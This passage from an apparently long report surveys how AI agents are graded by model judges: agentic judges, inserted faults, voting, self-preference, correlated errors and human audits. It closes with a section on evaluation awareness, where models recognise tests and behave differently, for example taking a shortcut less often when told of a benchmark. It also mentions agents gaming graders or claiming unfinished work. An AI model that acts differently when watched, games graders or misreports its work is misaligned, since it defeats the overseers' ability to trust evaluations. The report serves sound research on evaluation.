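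The second option makes the judge an agent too. Zhuge and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as "Agent-as-a-Judge" and tested it on software development. You and colleagues define it as a loop. The judge begins with a state s₀, which contains the run and the instructions. At each step it chooses a check aₜ, receives a result oₜ, and adds it to what it knows:

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

After the last check, the judge derives its verdict from the final state, ŷ = g(s_T). For the milk order, it might query the order book, find a delivery on Saturday, open Sam's inbox to see which day the agent promised, and fail the run. The checks can follow a fixed list or depend on earlier results. Several models that only vote on an overall score don't count as this kind of judge, because none of them obtains new evidence or examines another's findings.

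In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks covering web research, work with files and databases, and editing office documents. For files, databases and documents, they replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment so the judge could inspect the final state with tools. Replay only works if actions have the same effect every time, so they left out document tasks that didn't replay reliably. Replaying actions in a simulated shop with random customers would also require the original random numbers.

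Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 on a 100-point scale, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest for office documents. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on databases, probably because the recorded database commands already reveal much of what changed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them, so a stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools.

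Tools didn't always help. On file tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about seven points when it could inspect the files. GPT-5-mini's score on broad web searches rose in one harness and fell by almost ten points in another. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks that mostly test preferences.

A higher average F1 doesn't necessarily show which kind of mistake a judge makes less often. On file tasks, tools raised DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 from 60 to 73. The share of successful runs it wrongly failed fell from 30% to 9%, but the share of failed runs it wrongly passed stayed at 49%, so the improvement does little for an evaluator whose main worry is undeserved passes. The published rates imply 58 successful and 71 failed runs, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 62, slightly higher than DeepSeek's score without tools.

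Most of the remaining mistakes came after the judge had found the evidence. In a sample of its errors on file tasks, DeepSeek misread a tool's output in 56%, reasoned wrongly from correct evidence in 37%, and failed to use the necessary tools in 5%. Giving the judge more attempts to use its tools improved its scores, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4, 76.0 and 73.8 at its low, medium and high reasoning settings.

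One agent failed to rename a file as instructed. The judge correctly noted this, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Either the judge ran out of budget or the software that extracts verdicts picked up an earlier statement. In another case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, and it left one copy of each in place. The judge considered both readings of the instruction and called the agent's choice defensible. Shi and colleagues count this judgment as an error because the official checker requires every copy to move, though a person might well have agreed with the judge.

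### One pass over a long run

An agent operating a desktop computer may take more than a hundred steps, each with its own screenshot. *OSWorld-Pro* contains 305 tasks of this kind, with an average of nine subgoals to complete in order. For example, the agent must create a chart in a spreadsheet before pasting it into a presentation. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Annotating each task took five to twenty hours.

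Wang and colleagues tried three main designs for a judge that would do the same job:

1. The first asked a separate question for every combination of step and subgoal. An average trajectory of 55 steps and nine subgoals needs about 500 questions, before any follow-ups about progress. The questions can run in parallel, but each ignores the order of the subgoals.
2. The second went through the steps in order and told the judge which subgoals it had chosen for the earlier ones. This needs only one question per step, but each has to wait for the previous answer, and the prompts repeat much of the same information.
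3. The third sends every step and screenshot in a single request and asks for all the labels at once. The prompt tells the judge that the agent can only continue with its last subgoal or move on to the next.

They chose the third because it avoids the repetition and the waiting, but they don't report whether it was also the most accurate. This choice limits which models can be the judge, because a request can reach 500 megabytes and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors.

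The table compares three judges at their maximum reasoning setting with an independent human reviewer. The first four columns give macro-F1 for the labels on each step, on a 100-point scale. The fifth gives the share of subgoals whose final status the judge got right.

| Judge | Which subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Subgoals right | Cost for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6% | – |
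| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1% | $250 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9% | $155 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2% | $15 |

The models nearly match the reviewer in identifying what the agent was trying to do and whether it finished. They are much worse at recognising that a subgoal is impossible, for example because a menu lacks the required option. People labelled the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps, while Sol did so in 5.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore use the human labels to decide which subgoals count when they score agents, and use the model only to judge whether the agent completed them.

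Their headline score is stricter than any column in the table, because an agent passes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. If a judge is right about 94.1% of subgoals and its errors are independent, it judges all nine subgoals correctly in only 58% of tasks. Many errors won't change the verdict, since a task with one real failure fails anyway. But a single mistake by the judge can fail an agent that completed everything, so agreement on whole tasks can be much lower than agreement on subgoals.

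Labels for each step also reveal waste that a check of the final result would miss. At one point, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal.

### Cost and voting

Grading a trajectory in *OSWorld-Pro* costs about 82 cents with Sol as the judge. Luna costs 5 cents but misjudges about three more subgoals per hundred. Running a Claude Opus 5 agent costs $3.36 per task, so even Sol adds only about 24% to that cost. Judges that investigate with tools cost more, and Shi and colleagues ran only two models with tools on their full set because of the budget.

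An evaluator could instead spend the money on several judges and combine their verdicts. The voting rule then determines which errors become rarer. Suppose each judge passes 20% of failed runs and fails 10% of successful ones, and the judges' errors are independent.

| Rule | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| A run passes only if all three pass it | 0.8% | 27.1% |

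Requiring a unanimous vote to pass is better when an undeserved pass would be dangerous, as in a test of whether an agent can safely handle the shop's money. A majority vote is better for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

Real judges share many errors because they are trained on similar text and evaluate the same misleading trajectory. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 15% of runs, and all three are wrong together on two thirds of those. A majority vote then raises accuracy from 85% to only 89%, instead of the 94% calculated earlier for independent errors. Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap. Asking the same model three times mainly removes random variation. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, the average macro-F1 of repeated judgments differed by at most 0.6 points, so the average had little random variation to remove, although individual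 verdicts could still have changed.

Shared errors matter most when a panel also supplies the reference labels. For broad web searches, *AJ-Bench* takes its labels from a majority vote of six models, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as those six would look accurate.

Judges can also divide the work, with one reading the shop's emails and another checking its accounts. Their scores then measure different things, and averaging them would let a high score for the accounts offset a lie to a supplier. If two judges answer the same question and disagree, as they did about the width of the game board, someone should check the evidence before combining the scores.

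### Keeping the judge fixed

Scores from different months are comparable only if the judge hasn't changed. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the name alone doesn't show that the judge is the same. Li and colleagues name both of their judges and set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. A temperature of zero makes repeated verdicts more alike but doesn't guarantee that they will be identical.

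The reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Sol got 94.1% of subgoals right at its maximum setting. With reasoning turned off it got 83.8%, which was worse than the much cheaper Luna at its maximum. The rubric also needs a version number. Gupta and Chandwani track theirs separately from the tasks, so they could tell that agreement between judges had changed while the runs had not.

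An evaluator should publish the exact model version, its settings, the full prompt, the rubric and the code that extracts the verdict. Saving the trajectories also lets the evaluator replace a judge that the provider withdraws. While both judges are available, the evaluator can have them grade the same runs and measure how far the scores shift. If the old judge is already gone, the new one has to regrade all the earlier runs before anyone can compare them with later ones.

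## Where model judges go wrong

Keeping a judge fixed makes scores comparable over time, but a fixed judge also repeats its mistakes. Evaluators can look for those mistakes by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's, or by inserting a fault into a good run and checking whether the judge detects it.

### Human labels and inserted faults

With human labels, evaluators can test a judge on real agent runs, where faults are as common and as subtle as they are in practice. This makes the labels the natural basis for estimating how often the judge will be wrong in use. But people overlook faults too, so when a person and a judge disagree, either could be wrong. Most labels also record only that a run failed, so it's hard to tell which kinds of fault the judge misses.

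An evaluator inserts a fault by changing one thing in a run that went well. In the milk order, the supplier might still confirm delivery for Friday while the agent's email to Sam now promises Thursday. The evaluator knows which version is worse and exactly where the fault is. Since the two versions are otherwise the same, the evaluator can also check whether the judge reacts to the fault or would have objected to the run anyway.

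Inserting faults into an agent's run doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes. In real failures, one error often leads to others, and an inserted fault may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own mistake. The method also works only if the original run doesn't already contain the fault.

### Flagging a run without finding the fault

A judge can look much better or worse once its verdicts on faulty runs are compared with its verdicts on the unedited ones. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk for refunds and wrote a script that handles every case correctly. A program then copied the script's runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. This gave 300 faulty runs to judge alongside 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply to the customer is identical to the one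 in the clean version.

The judges were two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table shows the share of runs each judge flagged as faulty.

| Judge | Clean runs | Fault not visible in the reply | Invented promise in the reply | Agent stops too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reads the request and reply | 33% | 54.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 14B, checks every step | 0% | 100% | 18% | 96% |
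| 8B, checks every step | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

The judge that read only the request and reply flagged more than half of the runs whose fault doesn't show in the reply. It can't have detected those faults, because its input was identical to the input for the clean version of the same run. Instead, it tended to flag certain kinds of cases whether or not they contained a fault. For example, it flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, and some of the faults can occur only in runs with a refund.

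Mohammadi therefore measures

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged).

When the reply doesn't show the fault, Δ is 0 for the judge that reads only the reply and 1.00 for the same model when it checks every step. The 8B judge flagged 99% of all faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean run, so the 99% doesn't show that it can detect faults.

The judge's verdicts depend on its instructions as well as its input. When Mohammadi gave the 14B model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The model still flagged every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

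The judge that checked every step, on the other hand, hardly checked the reply. In 50 runs, the reply ended with one of four invented sentences, such as a claim to have cancelled the customer's subscription. The judge flagged all eight runs where the sentence was an apology that offered a voucher, but only one of the 42 runs with the other three sentences. In one run with the false claim about the subscription, it found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

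The percentages come from one environment and two small, old models, so stronger judges may do much better. But any judge that reads only the request and reply would still score zero, however capable it is, because the faulty and clean versions look the same to it. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its alarms could be false.

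### Faults in research, ordinary runs on phones

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses inserted faults to test judges of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. A language model edited one step of a run or one passage of a report to add a specific fault, and two annotators checked each of the 472 pairs of clean and faulty versions. Each judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the clean one a higher score. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the faults in reasoning, 54.5% of those in tool use and 47.5% of those in reports.

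Equal scores count as failures, so these figures can be worse than tossing a coin would give. A judge that gives both versions 4 out of 5 fails the pair, even if it detected the fault but treated it as too minor to affect the score. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning faults, which would be very unlikely unless it gave most pairs equal scores.

Judges did better when they scored smaller pieces of a run or report. With a rubric, scoring individual steps instead of whole runs raised GPT-5.4 from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning faults, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. Scoring the whole run or report worked better for faults that are visible only in context, such as a report that drifts off the question. Judges did worse when they had to pick the clean version from a group with four to seven faulty ones, especially when the faults were in the trajectories.

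Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, used human labels instead. Four agents attempted 289 tasks in 68 Android apps, and graduate students labelled the 931 resulting trajectories as successes or failures. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average before they discussed their differences. The researchers tried six judging methods, each with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge used one of the simplest methods, which gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots.

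When Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of an agent and a benchmark by success rate, the choice of judge could move a combination by up to 13 places. Each combination has only about 39 runs, so many success rates are probably close together and a few wrong verdicts can move a combination several places. The most accurate judge's success rates still correlated at 0.97 with those from human labels.

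A judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the judge ranked the agents. Precision alone didn't predict ranking quality. A judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, which lowers the ranking of agents whose successes are less obvious.

### Why some studies find high agreement

Other studies report much better results. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two conflicting values an agent acts on, such as loyalty and fairness. A model judge gives each trajectory 0, 1 or 2 points on each item of a rubric. Three psychologists scored 100 trajectories with the same rubrics, without seeing the judge's scores. The model's score matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. The most common disagreement was that the model gave 2 points where people gave 1, so it was too generous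 to partial successes. Some of the difference may come from the psychologists' instructions, though, which told them to choose the lower score when the evidence was ambiguous.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone assistants on vague requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The assistant has to work out the restaurant from the user's history and ask what time to book. On 100 trajectories, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the rubric criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of the whole-task verdicts.

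| Source | Faults | What the judge decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time to REFLECT* | Inserted | Which score to give each version of a whole run or report | Scores the clean version higher in at most 54.5% of pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | The agents' own | Whether the whole run succeeded | 76.4–90.9% agreement with people |
| Dong and colleagues | The agents' own | How many points one rubric item gets | 91.8% agreement |
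| Ning and colleagues | The agents' own | Whether the run meets one criterion | 95.7% agreement |

The judges with the highest agreement had much narrower questions to answer than a judge of research, which has to find an unknown fault in a long record and decide how much it matters. Ning and colleagues give their judge the user's profile and the details hidden from the assistant, so it mostly has to compare the booking with the correct restaurant and time. Dong and colleagues describe the behaviour that earns each score, and psychologists checked every rubric beforehand.

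How often a judge agrees with people also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a judge is always right about the 90% of runs whose result is obvious, and right half the time about the other 10%. It agrees with people on 95% of ordinary runs, but on only 50% of runs in a test limited to the difficult cases. The 95% figure helps to estimate an agent's success rate, while the 50% figure is more relevant to someone looking for a rare and subtle kind of misconduct.

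Some of the difference may also come from improvements in the models, since Claude Sonnet 5 is newer than the judges in the phone and research studies. None of these four studies ran the same judge on both ordinary runs and runs with inserted faults, so it's unclear how much each explanation contributes.

### Order, length and leniency

When a judge compares two pieces of work, their order can change the verdict. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) had a small Qwen2.5 model compare good answers with deliberately damaged copies, showing each pair in both orders. In English, the judge chose the good answer in 81.5% of its decisions, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs. Its average preference for one position was only 7 percentage points, because it favored the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, and many of these preferences cancelled out. An average can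 therefore hide how often order affects individual verdicts. Evaluators can show the judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match, which doubles the number of judgments.

KC also tested whether the judge would prefer answers padded with repeated sentences. The judge preferred the padded version 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi, with only ten original answers per language. *BabelJudge* includes similar tests for agents, such as adding redundant steps to a trajectory or corrupting a value that the agent passes to a tool. But KC reports results only for text, so the paper doesn't show how trajectory length affects the judge. The best evidence here on wrong values comes from Mohammadi, whose 14B judge caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product code.

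Longer work can also score higher because it is better. *Caesar* (2026), a study of web-research agents, found a correlation of 0.47 between length and score. The stronger agents wrote reports that were both longer and better, which explains the correlation without any bias toward length. Padding tests avoid this problem because the longer version is always worse.

Whether judges are too lenient depends on the model. Wang and colleagues examined the phone runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the judges marked a failure as a success in 71 of 78 such runs. They often accepted unfinished work or overlooked a condition, such as the requirement that the car park be the nearest one. With GPT-5-mini, the judges marked a success as a failure in 30 of 48 such runs. An evaluator who switched from one model to the other might mistake this difference for a change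 in the agents.

### Missing evidence and the agent's own account

When GPT-5-mini was the judge, its most common mistake was relying too much on the last screenshot. If an agent completed the task and then went back to the home screen, the judge could miss the success. Showing it more of the run would help in such cases. But in seven of the 48 runs, the change didn't appear in any screenshot, so the judge would need access to the phone's data, which an agentic judge might have.

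Judges can also credit an agent with work that it only claimed to have done. Besides the scripted runs, Mohammadi had the 14B Qwen model handle 60 support cases itself. A checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. When the same model acted as a judge that checks every step, it caught only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops in a rerun of the main test.

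The difference probably comes from the replies. The inserted early stops ended with a message asking the customer to wait. In the seven runs that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the matter. The judge may have accepted that reply as evidence that the matter was resolved. But the judge was the same model as the agent, so it may also have misinterpreted the procedure in the same way. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

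Even a judge that gathers its own evidence can defer to someone else's conclusion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave tool-using judges a false note about the result, supposedly from an earlier screening by an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judges had previously got right. Some judges checked the result and reached the correct conclusion, but still deferred to the note. Others invented support for it or stopped checking at the first sign that it was true. The experiment didn't test claims by the agent itself, which a judge might treat with more suspicion.

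### Favouritism or better work

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own work, and many judges also favour work by models from the same family. A judge that scores its own family highest isn't necessarily biased, because that family's work may be the best.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections made by models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad ones, the judges as a group no longer showed a preference for their own work.

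An evaluator can remove the effect of quality by comparing different judges' opinions of the same work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical answers and found self-preference. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The two GPT judges had the largest gaps, although their answers ranked second and fourth for quality. But a model that writes what it considers the best answer should also rank that answer highly. Some of the gap may therefore reflect consistent opinions about medicine, which would be a problem only if those opinions are wrong.

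Difficult questions can also make a judge seem to favor its own answers. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, the question may have been too hard for it both to answer and to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how often the judge makes the same mistake when the wrong answer comes from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess over that rate as self-preference.

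For agents, *GAUGE* (2026) compares judges from two companies on the same runs of simulated customer service. The calculation is a difference in differences. Suppose a Claude judge and a GPT judge give these average scores out of 7 (the numbers are invented):

| | Claude agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT judge | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Difference between the judges | 1.3 | 0.8 |

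The Claude judge scores the Claude agents a full point above the other agents. The GPT judge also scores them higher, by 0.5, so part of the lead may be real. Compared with the GPT judge, the Claude judge gives the other agents 0.8 points more, which could just be how it uses the scale. It gives the Claude agents 1.3 points more, and the difference of 0.5 is extra generosity towards its own family. In *GAUGE*, the actual extra generosity was 0.75 points for Claude Opus 4.8 compared with GPT-5.5, but the ranking of the agents stayed the same.

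This figure doesn't show which judge is biased. A GPT judge that unfairly marked down Claude agents would produce the same result, and if the other agents include GPT models, favouring them would increase the figure. To find out which judge is biased, the evaluator needs reference labels from experts or a reliable checker. The evaluator then has judges from several model families grade the same runs by every agent, and looks at the failed runs separately.

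Suppose a Claude judge passes 20% of the failed runs by Claude agents and 10% of the failed runs by other agents, while judges from other companies pass 12% and 10%. The Claude judge's gap is 10 points and the outside judges' gap is 2. Subtracting the outside judges' gap allows for the possibility that Claude's failures look more convincing to all judges, and the remaining 8 points look like favouritism. Real differences in success rates can't explain them, because all these runs failed. The evaluator should repeat the calculation for successful runs, since a judge can also favour its family by failing fewer of its successes.

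*Who Judges Matters* (2026) has judges from different model families grade work from different families. No judge scores its own output, so the design measures favouritism towards a family rather than towards a judge's own output.

### One family in every role

The problem gets worse when models from the same family play the agent, the customers, the umpire and the judge. Suppose these models all overestimate how much shoppers like handwritten signs. The agent spends a morning making signs. The umpire rules that sales rise by a third, the simulated customers compliment the shop, and the judge praises the agent's understanding of its market. Every role has behaved consistently and none has favoured the agent because of its family, but the high score depends on a belief that real shoppers might contradict.

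A better judge can't fix this afterwards, as with any umpire's error, so the evaluator has to rerun the month with a different umpire and different customers.

Evaluations often use the same model in more than one role. In *iPrefBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, judges the runs and is also one of the seven agents tested. It came second, behind another Claude model. Ning and colleagues report consistent results with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, which is some reassurance, although that check kept the same simulated user. The simulated user has little room to favour an agent, because it only answers the agent's questions, and 96.6% of the answers the researchers checked were accurate and volunteered nothing extra.

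*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a test of conversation, requires the simulated user, the judge and the tested model to come from different families. Yet its main experiment uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as both user and judge, and the 17 models it tests include Gemini models. The researchers also reran the judging with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *MirrorBench* (2026), which tests how human-like simulated users are, GPT-4o played both the assistant and the user. On one measure, its score as the user ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and the highest score came from GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o may rate its own style as more human-like, or it may give high scores to all simulated users.

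*Claw-Eval* (2026) replaced the simulated user and the judge at the same time and reran every conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of three agents solved in all three attempts, as a measure of reliability.

| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
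| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first every time, so it didn't owe its lead to having Claude as user and judge. But having its own family in those roles can help or hurt an agent. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the GPT-5.4 agent lost 13 points compared with the first row, while Claude lost 18 and Gemini 32, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini changed places. With Gemini in both roles, the Gemini agent lost slightly more than its rivals did.

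All these percentages are multiples of 1/38, which suggests that there were 38 tasks. Claude's lead of 2.6 points would then amount to one task. Because the simulated user and the judge changed together, the results can't show which one caused the differences. Separating their effects would take fairly little work, since an evaluator needs new runs for every combination of agent and simulated user, but all the judges can grade those same runs.

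### How much a second judge is worth

Because model judges share many of their errors, agreement between two of them is weak evidence. Statisticians express this as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten. If ρ is 1, they count as one.

Researchers have found high correlations between judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges classified short texts, and their errors had a correlation of 0.391. The nine were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong about 51 texts, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Anyone who treated a unanimous vote as near-certain would have accepted all 51 mistakes.

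Choosing judges from different model families helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.31 independent judges, and two from different families to 1.49. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. At the study's overall correlation of 0.36, no panel could be equivalent to more than 2.8 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

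Those three studies used text, and the correlation may differ for agent runs. But the phone study suggests that shared errors are common there too. GPT-5-mini's judging methods consistently passed 18 runs that had failed, and Qwen's consistently passed 17 of those, so adding a Qwen judge would have exposed almost none of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the runs both models got wrong are ambiguous.

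When an agent reports success and a judge from the same model family confirms it, both may have misread the task. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating such agreement as independent verification.

### Testing the remedies

**Another judge** is most useful when it comes from a different model family and reverses the order of two agents, because the evaluator then knows that the result depends on the judge, and people can review the runs that caused the reversal. Asking the same model again is less useful. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three verdicts from the 14B judge, which tripled the cost without a measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and the judge had missed 32 of them all three times. The judges should work separately, since the false notes in the experiment by Brown and colleagues show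 how easily an earlier verdict can influence a later one.

**Blinding** means hiding which model produced a run. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that labels can bias a judge in either direction, which is a good reason to remove names from trajectories. But a judge may still recognise a model's style or simply prefer it, as GDPval's human graders could, and blinding does nothing about beliefs that the judge and agent share. An evaluator can measure the effect of names by grading the same runs with the true label, a false one and none.

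**Evidence requirements** make the judge point to the step or record that supports its verdict. Checking each step worked well in Mohammadi's test, but the missed promises show that the final reply needs its own check. For the milk order, the judge would list every claim in the agent's email to Sam and find the supplier's message or database entry that supports each one. Judges sometimes invent evidence, so a program can then check that each cited message or entry exists, though it can't check that the judge interpreted them correctly.

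Judges also need a verdict for runs they can't decide. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds "insufficient" to pass and fail. The evaluator should report how often each agent receives this verdict. Otherwise, an agent that leaves few records could appear more successful than it is because its doubtful runs are dropped from the total.

**Human audit** is the only one of these remedies that can reveal errors shared by all the models, and only if people also review runs on which the judges agree. Suppose two judges grade 1,000 runs, disagree on 100, and are both wrong on 40 of the other 900. Auditors who review only the disagreements will miss those 40. A random sample of 150 agreed verdicts would contain about seven of them, enough for a rough estimate of how common these errors are.

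The audit also has to continue as agents improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge's error rate can change because each new version of an agent gives it different work to assess. A judge that correctly assessed 95% of last year's runs may do worse on a new agent whose failures are harder to recognise. Auditors therefore need a fresh sample of runs from each version, and they should check the environment itself as well as the agent's account of it.

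## Agents that recognise or exploit the test

Even a perfect judge can assess only what the agent did during the test. The agent may have behaved differently because it recognised the test, or it may have satisfied the grader without doing the task. In the corner shop, for example, an agent might deal honestly with suppliers only because it suspects someone is grading its honesty. It might also alter the recorded bank balance instead of selling anything.

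### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models notice inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Each generation notices more, so an environment that seemed real to one model may seem artificial to its successor.

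In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured models' awareness of being tested. They first counted how often models mentioned a possible test unprompted. They then asked models directly, either which of two transcripts came from a test or, at the end of a finished run, whether that run was a test.

The first method misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in this study, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Models also often raised the possibility of a test and later treated the situation as real, so a mention doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested. The second method can overstate awareness, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not have wondered about it while working.

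A third method is to check the model's internal activity for signs of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of turns in the behavioural tests, the internal activity suggested awareness but the output didn't mention it. The output did mention it in 1.1% of turns, and checking the internal activity missed most of those.

Developers now publish such figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with two for Anthropic's models. The figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

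| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks where the written reasoning shows awareness | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Runs in Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage where the written reasoning shows awareness | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test transcripts where internal activity suggests awareness | About 29% | *Evaluation Awareness* |
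| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Test transcripts where internal activity connects awareness to a choice | 43% | cheema |

These rates depend heavily on the tasks and the method, so using them to compare developers would be a mistake. Astra's rate alone varies from 9.6% to 50.6%. Comparisons within one method are safer, and they mostly show higher rates in newer models. On the measure that gave 43% for Mythos 5.2, three earlier Claude models scored between 32% and 36%. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

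### What a rate shows about behaviour

To tell whether awareness of the test changed an agent's behaviour, and whether for better or worse, evaluators need to compare its runs with runs in which it was less aware. A high rate of awareness alone doesn't show either.

In one such comparison, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, tested whether six models respect warnings that block their way, then looked at similar situations in real coding sessions. Surprisingly, every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

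The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for one of those instructions. But the warnings that models misread may also have been harder to interpret, and the researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

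Changing what a model is told gives more direct evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, on a task with a tempting shortcut. When told in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The added line probably caused the drop, but the experiment used only one environment, and a model may react differently to being told about a test than to suspecting one itself.

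Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Opus 4.6 that is associated with being tested. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, according to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would wonder this in real use too.

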